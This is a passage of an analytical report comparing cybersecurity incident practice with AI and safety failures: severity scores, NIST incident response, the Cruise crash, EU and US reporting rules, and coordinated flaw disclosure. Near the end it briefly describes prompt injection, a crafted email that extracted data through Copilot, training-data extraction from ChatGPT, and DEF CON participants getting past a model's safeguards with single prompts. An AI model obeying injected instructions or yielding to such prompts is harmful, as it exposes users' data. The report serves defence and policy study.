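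| Negligible | No injuries (S0) | Little or no loss | No noticeable effect |

The engineers separately rate how feasible the attack is. They can do this using the exploitability part of CVSS, without its ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. They then combine the damage and feasibility ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The difficulty of the attack affects this risk value but doesn't change the safety rating of a severe injury.

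A 2015 hack shows why carmakers needed such a method. The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee from miles away through its entertainment system's mobile connection. They disabled the transmission while Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist who had agreed to take part, was driving on a motorway near St Louis, and the car slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch.

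Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days of Greenberg's article. It offered owners a software update on a USB stick, and the mobile network Sprint blocked the route the researchers had used.

An engineer applying the later standard to the Jeep would probably rate the safety impact as severe, since losing the brakes could kill someone. The operational impact would also be severe. The privacy impact might be major, because the researchers could also track the car's location. If a software bug had caused the same brake failure, ISO 26262 would probably put the danger in its highest severity class, S3, which corresponds to "severe". But a scale of actual physical harm would put the demonstration at its lowest level, because nobody was hurt.

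The two standards can share safety ratings because both describe injuries to people on the road. Engineers can also calculate a separate risk value for each category, so they don't have to combine deaths and stolen data in one value. But if a company uses one table for all its risk values, a "severe" loss of privacy gets the same value as a "severe" injury if the attacks are equally feasible, which brings back some of the equivalence that Mylius avoids.

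The exposure rating in ISO 26262, however, doesn't suit attacks, because a hacker can wait for a dangerous situation before acting. The ratings in ISO/SAE 21434 don't rise with the number of cars at risk, even though one flaw can affect a whole fleet, as the Jeep's did. EVITA, an earlier European research project on vehicle security, accounted for this by adding a higher severity class for deaths in several vehicles.

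ISO/SAE 21434 also has no category for discrimination. If a car's pedestrian detector missed dark-skinned people more often than others, engineers could rate the possible injuries but not the unequal treatment.

### A scale for flaws in AI agents

Security specialists are also extending their severity scales to AI. OWASP's AIVSS covers AI agents, which pursue goals and act through other software. OWASP released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

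An analyst starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and then rates the agent on ten factors that could make an attack worse. These include how far the agent acts without approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers past sessions and whether it can change its own code. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The formulas in OWASP's document are:

- uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier
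- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections and falls to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker sends a customer service agent a message that it passes on, causing other agents to fail. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1 and the factors total 8. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 2.25. This raises the final score to 9.4, which moves the flaw from "high" to "critical".

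OWASP tells users not to average the scores, because they are ordinal, and to pay more attention to the severity band than to the decimal. This is good advice, but OWASP's own formula adds and multiplies ratings as if they were quantities. OWASP also describes the CVSS score as a floor for the risk, although strong protections can reduce the result well below it. For example, an agent whose flaw had a CVSS score of 9.4 and an uplift of 0.52 would score 6.6 with a mitigation factor of 0.67.

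AIVSS can cover some accidents. OWASP's examples include an agent that misunderstands an instruction to clear a cache and deletes a computer's files, which damages integrity and availability even if no attacker is involved. But the score starts from a technical flaw, so it doesn't measure harm from bias or crashes.

Suppose a biased fraud classifier acts without approval and can't explain its decisions. An analyst might give it 1 for autonomy, 1 for opacity and 0 for the other eight factors. If its security is intact, its CVSS score is 0 and its AIVSS score is 10 × 0.2 × 0.97, or 1.9 after rounding. An unbiased classifier with the same design would also score 1.9.

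An analyst could score a flaw in an agent that drives a car, but the score wouldn't measure how many people a crash killed.

### What the two fields can share

The most useful parts of a severity scale to share across both kinds of incident are those that describe what happened to people. Safety failures have no equivalent of the parts that describe an attacker.

| Part of a scale | Can both fields use it? | Reason |
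|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Yes | An injury is equally bad with or without an attacker |
| Financial loss | Yes | Both fields can use dollars if they count the same costs |
| Number of people affected | Yes, as a separate entry | Large numbers can hide how much each person lost |
| How far people can undo the harm | Yes | Stolen records and lost months in jail can both be impossible to restore |
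| Privacy, discrimination and other rights | Yes, with written definitions | There is no agreed price for them |
| Response priority | Only in part | Both fields need one, but different people may have to respond |
| How often a dangerous situation occurs | No | An accident depends on chance, but an attacker can choose the moment |
| Ease of attack and identity of the attacker | No | A safety failure needs no attacker |

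Even the parts that can be shared would work better if raters recorded the underlying numbers next to the levels. Writing "level 3, one death" for the Tempe crash would take hardly any more work than "level 3", and it would distinguish that crash from one that killed 90 people. The numbers would also let researchers apply a different scale later without investigating every incident again.

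## Which incident response practices carry over from security to AI failures?

Most of the steps security teams follow after a breach also make sense after an AI failure. In both cases, someone has to notice the problem, stop it from spreading, fix it and learn from it. The skills and evidence needed for each step carry over less well, because a team that can lock out an intruder may not know how to tell whether a fraud model has become less accurate. The biggest gap comes after the system is working again, when someone has to find the people it treated wrongly and remedy the harm.

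### The response cycle

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025; NIST Special Publication 800-61, revision 3) is NIST's current guide to incident response. It replaces the simpler four-phase cycle of the 2012 version: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. That cycle suited a time when most incidents were narrow and a separate team could deal with them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so organisations can't wait until it is finished to share what they have learned.

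The new cycle has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, such as deciding who has authority and listing the systems that need protection. Detect covers searching for signs of an attack. Respond includes triage (deciding which incidents are most urgent), containment, and eradication (removing the cause, called repair below). Recover covers returning to normal operation. Lessons from every function feed into a continuous review, which NIST calls Improvement.

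The guide deals only with cybersecurity, and all seven of its examples involve an attacker, so a company that wants to use the cycle for AI failures has to adapt it. This applies even to a classifier that discriminates illegally, although the guide's definition of an incident includes violations of law.

### The same steps in three cases

Suppose ransomware locks a hospital's records. In a second incident, a fleet of driverless cars has a perception fault, so its software misinterprets sensor data and often fails to recognise cyclists at dusk. In a third, an insurer's fraud classifier has drifted: it has become less accurate because the claims it receives no longer resemble its training data.

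| Step | Ransomware in a hospital | Perception fault in a fleet | Drifted fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Keep backups out of an intruder's reach; practise working on paper | Record every car's software version; plan how to restrict or stop the fleet | Save every score with its inputs; train staff to take over |
| Detection | Locked files, a ransom note, unusual logins | Near misses, sudden braking, complaints from cyclists | A change in the number of flags, successful appeals, random checks |
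| Triage | Which patients are in danger? | How badly could someone be hurt, and how many cars share the fault? | How many people are losing money, and how fast? |
| Containment | Disconnect infected computers; block stolen accounts | Keep the cars off the road at dusk, or stop them all | Stop automatic refusals; let staff decide |
| Repair | Delete the malware; close the way in | Correct or retrain the perception software | Retrain on recent claims |
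| Recovery | Restore clean backups, most urgent services first | Test the new software, then return the cars in stages | Test error rates for each group, then bring back automation in stages |
| Review | How did the intruder get in? | Why did testing miss the fault? | When did accuracy start to fall? |

Preparation carries over with few changes. Nelson and colleagues recommend that a response policy name the people who may disconnect or shut down a system, which is just as useful for a car fleet as for a hospital network. Practice exercises, lists of systems and an agreed way for outsiders to report problems also carry over.

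**Detection** needs the most new evidence. Security staff look for traces of an intruder, but a perception fault or a drifted model leaves none, because the software is running as its developers built it. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example receives its million claims over a year. Repair prices then rise, so honest claims get larger and begin to resemble the frauds in the training data. The classifier now flags 5% of honest claims instead of 2%.

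| | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims flagged per year | 19,800 | 49,500 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged per year | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Flags per week | 535 | 1,106 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 29% | 14% |

Chance alone would rarely move the weekly number of flags by more than about 45, so the increase is obvious within a week. But managers could easily mistake it for a wave of fraud. To tell the two apart, investigators could check 200 randomly chosen flags. They would expect about 58 to be correct before the drift and only 28 after it, whereas a real wave of fraud would raise the share of correct flags. Statisticians do this kind of check routinely, but few security teams do anything like it.

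**Triage** carries over in part. Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the system, the disruption, the data affected and the difficulty of recovery. They also list the attacker's identity and the attack's progress, which don't apply to accidents. A classifier that has drifted could rank last in a security team's queue because its service is still running and nobody has stolen data. A severity level based on harm to people would help, as would an estimate of how many more people the system will harm each day.

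In all three cases, **containment** means stopping the harm without waiting to understand it, but what has to be stopped differs. A hospital can disconnect the infected computers and keep using the others, but taking one faulty car off the road achieves little when every car runs the same software. Security teams sometimes delay containment to watch an intruder and gather evidence, although Nelson and colleagues warn that this is dangerous and advise consulting lawyers first. There is no good reason to leave a faulty car on the road to gather evidence, since engineers can replay its recorded data.

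**Repair** requires different specialists and different evidence that the fix worked. A security team can confirm that a patch is installed and the malware is gone. Retraining changes a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, so engineers have to measure its errors again, including on cases it used to get right. To be 95% confident that the repaired software misses fewer than one cyclist in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 independent test encounters without a miss, in conditions that resemble real streets at dusk.

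**Recovery** is easy to recognise in a hospital, because staff can open the records again. The insurer's software never stopped working, so its managers have to decide what error rate is low enough to count as recovery. The advice from Nelson and colleagues otherwise carries over well. They recommend checking a repaired system before it goes back into use and watching it closely afterwards.

**Post-incident review** hardly needs to change, because in all three cases people have to establish the order of events, look for underlying causes and write down what they will do differently.

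### Finding and repaying people

Nelson and colleagues explain how to notify people affected by a breach, but not how to compensate them. Companies sometimes compensate victims, for example by refunding stolen money or paying for credit monitoring. But they rarely have to reconsider a decision about each person, as the insurer now must.

If the drift lasted six months, the classifier flagged 28,750 claims, and about 24,750 of those flags were wrong. Roughly 9,900 of the errors would have happened even without the drift, but the insurer can't tell which ones, and those claimants deserve a correction too. If a caseworker needs two hours to reopen a claim, the whole job will take about 34 people a full year. They will also have to correct any fraud warnings the insurer passed to other companies and deal with further losses, such as interest on a loan a claimant took out because the payment never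 came.

The insurer could save time by paying everyone it had flagged, but it would also pay about 4,000 fraudulent claimants. Waiting for complaints would cost less but miss anyone who had given up. The Dutch government has faced the same choice between speed and accuracy, and its costly recovery operation may still have paid thousands of people who were not victims.

To do any of this, the insurer needs to know what the classifier received, which version was running and what happened to the claim afterwards. Security logs mostly record who used a system and what they changed, so they may not contain this information.

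After a ransomware attack, hospitals could borrow from this kind of work by searching for patients whose test or operation was delayed and checking whether they were harmed, instead of treating the incident as over once the computers work again.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had emergency pagers, severity levels and a written response playbook, but still handled its worst crash badly. The most detailed account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. The firm represented Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators.

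On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. According to Cruise, its software mistook the collision for a side impact. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over was meant as containment, since it normally gets a damaged car out of traffic, but here it probably made the woman's injuries worse. Developers need to test such containment responses as carefully as ordinary driving, which is also the lesson of the Baidu stoppage in Wuhan.

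| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 pm | The crash |
| Within 20 minutes | Cruise pages its staff and opens an online "war room" |
| 2:14 am | The full 45-second video is ready, but nobody gets an alert for another four hours |
| 3:45 am | An engineer tells the war room that the car apparently moved with the woman underneath |
| 6:00 to 6:45 am | Staff discuss the dragging in two meetings, one of them for senior leaders |
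| 10:30 and 11:30 am | Cruise briefs NHTSA and California's motor vehicle department without mentioning it |
| 12:40 pm | Engineers ask whether to ground the fleet |
| 3:30 pm | City officials see the full video clearly and ask about the dragging |
| Evening | Cruise closes the war room |

More than 200 employees passed through the war room, but they soon focused mainly on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision. At least one employee told investigators that staff had abandoned the playbook because it took too much manual work. Cruise kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after its leaders had learned otherwise.

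When employees briefed regulators, they tried to play the full video instead of explaining what had happened. A poor internet connection kept interrupting it, and they didn't describe what the regulators might have missed. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours, but the motor vehicle department said it had learned about the dragging from another agency.

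Cruise's chief executive and chief operating officer decided not to ground the fleet because they thought its overall safety record did not justify doing so. The chief executive called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". He may have been right about that, but every car had the same fault and Cruise did not yet have a repair. The cars kept driving in California for three more weeks, until the motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then paused driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles for an update that would have kept the car still after the crash.

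Cruise's fines were small. In January 2024 it offered the utilities commission $75,000 when it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million (Fortune, 2024), and it eventually paid $112,500. It also paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. Losing the permit did far more damage than the fines, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

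Good security practice would have helped with much of this. Nelson and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance who must be told what, giving regular updates and tracking each incident until recovery is complete. But a breach playbook would not have helped Cruise decide whether to keep a fleet with a rare, dangerous fault on the road. That decision needed safety engineers with the authority to stop the cars, or at least a rule agreed on before the crash.

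### Guidance written for AI

NIST is now working on guidance for AI incidents. At its workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing these incidents into two categories (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). In one, an attacker compromises an AI system, for example by stealing a model or corrupting its training data. In the other, the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. They planned to update existing cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and to develop new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, in separate workstreams.

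NIST groups misuse with malfunction, so its division differs slightly from the one used here between breaches and safety failures. A criminal using a model to help make a weapon falls in the same category as a model giving false answers by accident, though the responses would be very different. The first calls for closing an account and perhaps contacting the police, and the second for correcting the model. The planned recommendations also concentrate on national security and public safety, which covers a robotaxi crash but might not cover a fraud classifier whose accuracy has drifted.

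Even for attacks, it isn't obvious how much new guidance is needed. In his workshop slides, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) asked which real incidents would justify new guidance. He pointed out that AI can be the victim of an attack, a means of deception, or extra labour for attackers or defenders, and that only the first fits NIST's working definition. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a more convincing email, for instance, the company that falls for it may not need to respond differently.

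In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents in which advanced AI agents act outside their instructions, according to the National Law Review.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives more detailed advice in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). In the summary, the group counts drift and bias as incidents, alongside attacks and misuse, and tells companies to keep playbooks for them. But all six sample playbooks and all five case studies deal with attacks. The insurer would find some useful general advice, such as adding human review and testing a repaired model for fairness, but no worked example of its own problem.

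The framework also suggests containing an incident by reverting to an earlier version of the model. This works well after a faulty update. It usually won't help with drift, where the claims have changed since the model was trained, because an earlier version would have learned from even older claims.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, puts more emphasis on accidents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the plan sets out what to do with the system in the meantime.

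Such a plan works only if the insurer has the resources for it. If staff must decide every flagged claim and each takes two hours, 1,106 flags a week will require about 59 full-time caseworkers, compared with 29 before the drift. An insurer that has replaced most of its caseworkers with the software can't carry out the plan.

Brennen also lists nine topics for a response policy. They include who makes decisions, how to reproduce the failure and how to preserve evidence, but not compensation.

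For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. They were ranking priorities for AI security, however, so the result is weak evidence about accidents. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

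### How often is there an attacker?

Most of the sample playbooks are for attacks, but Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 had no attacker. Williams and Yampolskiy also found few malicious cases in their smaller set. Both counts rely on public reports, so they could easily miss attacks that victims didn't notice or disclose.

In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, the share of incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The tracker covers only reported incidents, which a language model classified, and a falling share doesn't mean there were fewer accidents.

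The increase probably doesn't mean that attackers have turned to driverless cars and fraud classifiers. Fraud and scams make up a growing share of the tracker's incidents, and systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of them. When a criminal uses a cloned voice to trick someone into sending money, the voice software may be working as intended, and nobody has broken into it. The 95% figure and the MIT trend therefore measure somewhat different things. When a narrow system suddenly starts making mistakes, an accident is still a better first guess than an attack.

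### One team or several?

The best argument for a combined security and AI team is that nobody knows at first whether there is an attacker. If a car misreads a speed limit, the cause could be a weakness in its software or tape that someone stuck on the sign.

Suppose 2,000 AI systems malfunction and 5% of the malfunctions are attacks, in line with Brennen's figure. Investigators look for a warning sign, such as a strange pattern in the inputs, that appears in 60% of attacks and 5% of accidents. They will see it in 60 of the 100 attacks and 95 of the 1,900 accidents, so a malfunction with the sign has only about a 39% chance of being an attack. A security team that assumed an attack would usually be wrong, but a safety team that ignored the possibility would miss many attacks. Both teams therefore need to look at the same evidence early.

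Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation with several response teams make them part of one coordinated body, so that they share information and follow consistent procedures. They mean security teams that cover different parts of a large organisation, but the reasoning also applies to teams that cover different kinds of failure.

On the other hand, security incidents and AI failures call for different habits. Security responders often keep an investigation quiet to avoid alerting the intruder, while people at risk from a faulty car need a quick warning. Reopening thousands of insurance claims after an AI failure can take a year or more, which would leave an emergency team less time for the next ransomware attack. If security staff run the combined team, they may also deal with accidents only when they have time to spare.

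Cruise's experience suggests that putting responders in one room does not ensure that they share information. Its war room brought together engineers, lawyers and public relations staff, yet some of the employees who briefed officials said they had not known that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise lacked someone responsible for making sure that the engineers' findings reached the people who needed them.

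There is little direct evidence on which arrangement works better, but a mixture seems most sensible. A company could have one place to report problems and one incident lead, who can stop any system and call in security staff, safety engineers or statisticians as the facts become clearer. A small company might have the same few people do most of this, with outside specialists on call. A separate group with its own budget and staff should handle compensation. The people who built or approved the classifier should help that group understand the errors but shouldn't decide which complaints are valid.

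## Do reporting and disclosure rules treat the two alike?

The rules don't treat the two quite alike. Organisations usually have to report a security incident within hours or days, while the rules for AI failures allow days or weeks. But few of these rules depend on whether there was an attacker. Most of the security rules apply when an event compromises data or computer systems, and a biased classifier can harm thousands of people without doing either. The difference is larger for flaws that haven't yet hurt anyone. Security researchers have had a shared way of reporting such flaws since 1999, while AI researchers are still building one.

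### Six reporting rules

Reporting rules give some indication of which harms lawmakers take seriously. Four of the rules below are European. The AI Act covers AI systems, NIS2 covers the cybersecurity of services such as energy, transport and health care, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms. The other two are American. NHTSA's order, as amended in June 2025, covers crashes involving automated driving, and a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule covers listed companies.

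| Rule | Trigger | Threshold | First deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system directly or indirectly causes harm | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority |
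| NIS2 | An event compromises data or services at an important organisation | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours | National cyber response team or regulator |
| GDPR | A security failure exposes, alters or destroys personal data | Any breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
| DORA | An unplanned event compromises a financial firm's computer systems | "Major", which normally means that it affects critical services and passes further tests | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and normally within 24 hours of discovery | Financial regulator |
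| NHTSA order | A crash within 30 seconds of automated driving or advanced driver assistance being in use | Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days | NHTSA |
| SEC rule | A cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Important to a reasonable investor ("material") | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | SEC and the public |

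The deadlines are hard to compare directly because they start at different moments. A listed company that takes two weeks to decide that a breach is material can wait almost three weeks to tell investors, although the SEC forbids unreasonable delay in deciding. Driverless car companies also get more time to report minor crashes, which they report to NHTSA monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

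None of the four security and data rules strictly requires that an attacker caused the incident. A faulty update like CrowdStrike's could count as an incident under NIS2 or DORA, and an organization may have to report under the GDPR that an employee emailed patient files to the wrong address. The SEC has said that an accidental exposure of data can also count as a cybersecurity incident.

DORA comes closest to treating an attack as more serious in itself. An accident that affects a bank's critical services is "major" only if it meets two further criteria, such as affecting more than 10% of the service's customers and costing more than €100,000. A successful break-in to those services that could lead to data losses is major even if it meets no other criterion. The difference may be more a precaution than a judgement about harm, since an intruder already inside can do more damage later.

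### A death, a blackout and a breach of rights

The six rules differ more in which harms they cover than in how they treat attackers.

| Rule | A death | Disrupted infrastructure | A breach of rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | 10 days | 2 days if serious and irreversible | 15 days, or 2 if it counts as widespread |
| NIS2 | Counts as damage to others, if a compromised system caused it | 24 hours | Counts only if it came from a compromised system |
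| GDPR | Counts only if it came from a personal data breach | Same | 72 hours, but only for a personal data breach |
| DORA | Not one of the tests | Within hours, for critical financial services | Not one of the tests, though data losses are |
| NHTSA order | 5 days | Not covered | Not covered |
| SEC rule | Counts only if a cyber incident caused it and it matters to investors | Same | Same |

A shorter reporting deadline doesn't necessarily mean a more serious harm. Article 73 allows five times as long to report a death as to report a damaged power grid, but lawmakers can hardly have thought the death less serious. A fast report is most useful when other people can still avoid the harm. Suppose an intruder is using a shared supplier to break into 20 more companies a day. A regulator who hears about it after one day can warn everyone else when there are 20 victims, but after 15 days there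 are 300. A report can't help someone who has already died, and investigators often need time to find out whether the AI caused the death.

This reasoning explains NIS2 better than Article 73, whose two-day limit applies to infrastructure damage that is already irreversible. Europe's medical device rules have the same three limits: two days for a serious threat to public health, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The AI Act's drafters probably adapted that pattern instead of ranking the harms afresh.

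Ten days may be too long when many machines share a fault. If a defect in a fleet's driving software causes one dangerous event every five days, two more could happen before the company has to report the first. Even a prompt crash report can leave out the most important fact, as Cruise's did.

The reporting thresholds are better evidence of regulators' priorities than the deadlines are. One death is enough to require a report under NHTSA's rules and Article 73, whereas DORA's thresholds are based mainly on large numbers of affected customers and large losses. The GDPR has the lowest threshold, since a company may have to report the loss of a single person's file. But thresholds also depend on how many reports a regulator can read, so they don't rank incidents purely by harm either.

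The two fields differ most on rights. Under the GDPR, a company that accidentally exposes a list of job applicants has 72 hours to report the breach. If its hiring software unfairly rejects the same applicants but keeps their data secure, that rule doesn't apply. Article 73 of the EU AI Act would cover the rejections if they broke a law protecting fundamental rights, but its 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the software's provider or the employer becomes aware of the incident. Michigan's fraud system made false accusations for 23 months, and such a rule would not have shortened that period unless someone had recognised the problem.

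### Article 73 after the Omnibus

So far, Article 73 requires providers to report failures in few AI systems, if any. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for these systems. According to the National Law Review, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page still has the original reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. Even after the high-risk rules apply, the Act will cover most older systems only once their design changes significantly.

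Many kinds of narrow AI will remain outside Article 73. The Act leaves cars to separate vehicle rules, so a death like the one in Tempe would not have to be reported under it. The Act also exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its credit-scoring category, and its insurance category covers only life and health insurance. A car or home insurer whose fraud classifier has drifted would probably have nothing to report. The high-risk categories do include software that decides who gets public benefits, most hiring software, and much of the face recognition that police use.

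Companies also lack settled guidance on what to report. The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, nearly two months late. In its notice, *AI Act* (European Commission, 2025), the Commission asked for examples of overlap with other reporting rules. The comment period closed on 7 November 2025, and it is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the Act's definition of a serious incident for using vague or undefined terms. For example, a company can't easily tell how indirectly its system can cause harm before the harm no longer counts as a serious incident.

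### A corrupted triage model

One event can trigger several reports. Suppose that in late 2028 a large European hospital uses a newly bought AI model to rank emergency patients by urgency. An intruder alters the model so that it rates chest pain as minor, and a patient dies of a heart attack in the waiting room. Staff discover the change at 9 am on Monday and tell the model's maker that morning.

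The model would probably count as a medical device, because doctors use its output to decide on treatment. Under Article 73, makers of high-risk medical devices have to report only breaches of rights, since the medical device rules already cover injuries and deaths.

| Report | If an intruder altered the model | If the maker's own update was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital to the cyber response team (NIS2) | By 9 am on Tuesday, with more detail by 9 am on Thursday | Same, if the fault compromised the hospital's service |
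| Hospital to the data protection authority (GDPR) | By 9 am on Thursday, if the intruder exposed or altered patients' data | Probably none |
| Maker to the medical device regulator | Within 10 days, because of the death | Same |
| Maker to the authority chosen for Article 73 | Within 15 days, but only for a breach of rights | Same |

The patient's death is equally bad in both columns, but when an intruder is involved, at least one extra report is likely and the first deadline is one day instead of ten. This is reasonable if the intruder might attack other hospitals. But if the maker sent a faulty update to 200 hospitals, they need a warning just as urgently. Under the medical device rules, the maker must report immediately once it has established a link between the device and the death, or thinks one is reasonably possible, with an outer limit of ten days.

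The exemption could also split one event between two reports. If the altered model gave disabled patients a lower priority, Article 73 would require the maker to report the discrimination but not the death. The two reports might go to different authorities, and somebody would have to notice that they describe the same event.

Once a provider has reported a serious incident under Article 73, it must also tell the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the AI system and could affect a later search for the cause. The hospital should therefore switch the model off and keep a copy before anyone repairs it.

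The law firm Latham & Watkins says the Commission's draft guidance addresses how Article 73 fits with other European reporting duties. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a single online entry point for several of these duties, including those under NIS2, the GDPR and DORA. That would save the hospital some paperwork, but the hospital would still have to apply different thresholds and meet different deadlines.

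### How security researchers disclose flaws

The six rules apply mainly after an incident. Security researchers and software makers handle flaws that could lead to one through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to write a patch. The two then publish the details, so that users know what to install and attackers have less time to exploit the flaw. If the maker ignores the report, the researcher can publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to cooperate.

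Each publicly known vulnerability can get an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, such as CVE-2019-20634, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw without confusion. The identifier contains the year and a serial number. MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, manages the system and authorises other organisations to issue identifiers. Other standard lists name the affected products and the type of weakness, and a separate system, CVSS, provides a severity score.

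In 2021, the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, asked what would happen if machine learning flaws got CVE identifiers, in slides titled *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, found two identifiers for machine learning systems themselves. One was for an email filter that revealed so much about its scores that an outsider could build a copy and practise evading it. But when the security company Skylight Cyber found a way to sneak malware past a detector made by Cylance, another security company, the flaw received a warning notice and no CVE identifier. More identifiers have been issued since the 2024 paper, including one from Microsoft in 2025 for a flaw that let a crafted email extract data through its Copilot assistant.

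### Why many AI flaws don't fit

The Copilot flaw fits the CVE system because an attacker could use it to steal data and Microsoft could fix it. A mistaken or biased classifier is harder to fit into that system.

First, the flaw may be statistical. One working demonstration is usually enough to prove a software vulnerability, but people expect a classifier to make some mistakes, so one mistake doesn't show that anything is wrong. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose maker claims that it wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000. If a customer reports five false alarms from 1,000 randomly chosen harmless files, the claim is probably false, because a detector that good would raise five or more only about 0.4% of the time. But if the customer picked the five out of 20,000 harmless files, they aren't evidence against the claim, since the maker's own figure predicts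 about 20.

Whether something is a flaw can also depend on the context. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a chatbot reads. This may hardly matter if the chatbot can only produce text, but it could be disastrous if the chatbot can also read someone's email. Microsoft's reward programme for AI bugs therefore excluded prompt injections unless they gave access to other users' private information. A fraud classifier's error rate also matters more when nobody reviews the transactions it flags.

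A flaw in an AI model may have no patch, so the maker might have to retrain the model, change its design or tell customers to stop using it for certain decisions. A later version can bring the problem back. Many companies also run their models on their own servers and update them without announcing a new version, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce a flaw or check that it is gone.

Coordinated disclosure is still possible for AI despite these difficulties. Cattell and colleagues mention a group that found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. But that flaw was easy to demonstrate, and its victims didn't have to prove that a pattern of decisions was unfair.

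Cattell and colleagues propose changing the test. Under their scheme, a developer publishes a document stating what its system is for, how well it should work and what its known limits are. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside that stated purpose and scope, whether or not it affects security. A dangerous weakness that the developer has declared would therefore not count, although it does count as a flaw elsewhere in this comparison. The reporter submits the inputs and outputs as evidence. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the developer won't publish. The reporting system would also keep the evidence and retest later versions automatically.

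The weakness is that few failures count as violations if the developer promises very little. Cattell and colleagues try to solve this by adding common uses to the document even if the developer never intended them. For example, if many employers began using a general text classifier to screen job applicants, biased screening would become reportable. Somebody would still have to decide how common a use must be and collect usage figures, which the developer may be reluctant to share.

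### A trial with 495 hackers

The scheme had its first large test in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had deliberately overstated the model's abilities in its documentation. In two days, participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

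Most reports failed the first check. Many hackers submitted a single prompt that made OLMo produce something harmful, because they were used to security, where one successful attack is enough. The judges wanted evidence that the failure was systematic. On the first day they introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples and kept $500 for broader failures. Participants then produced so many single-prompt attacks on the safeguards that the judges stopped paying for them by the end of the day.

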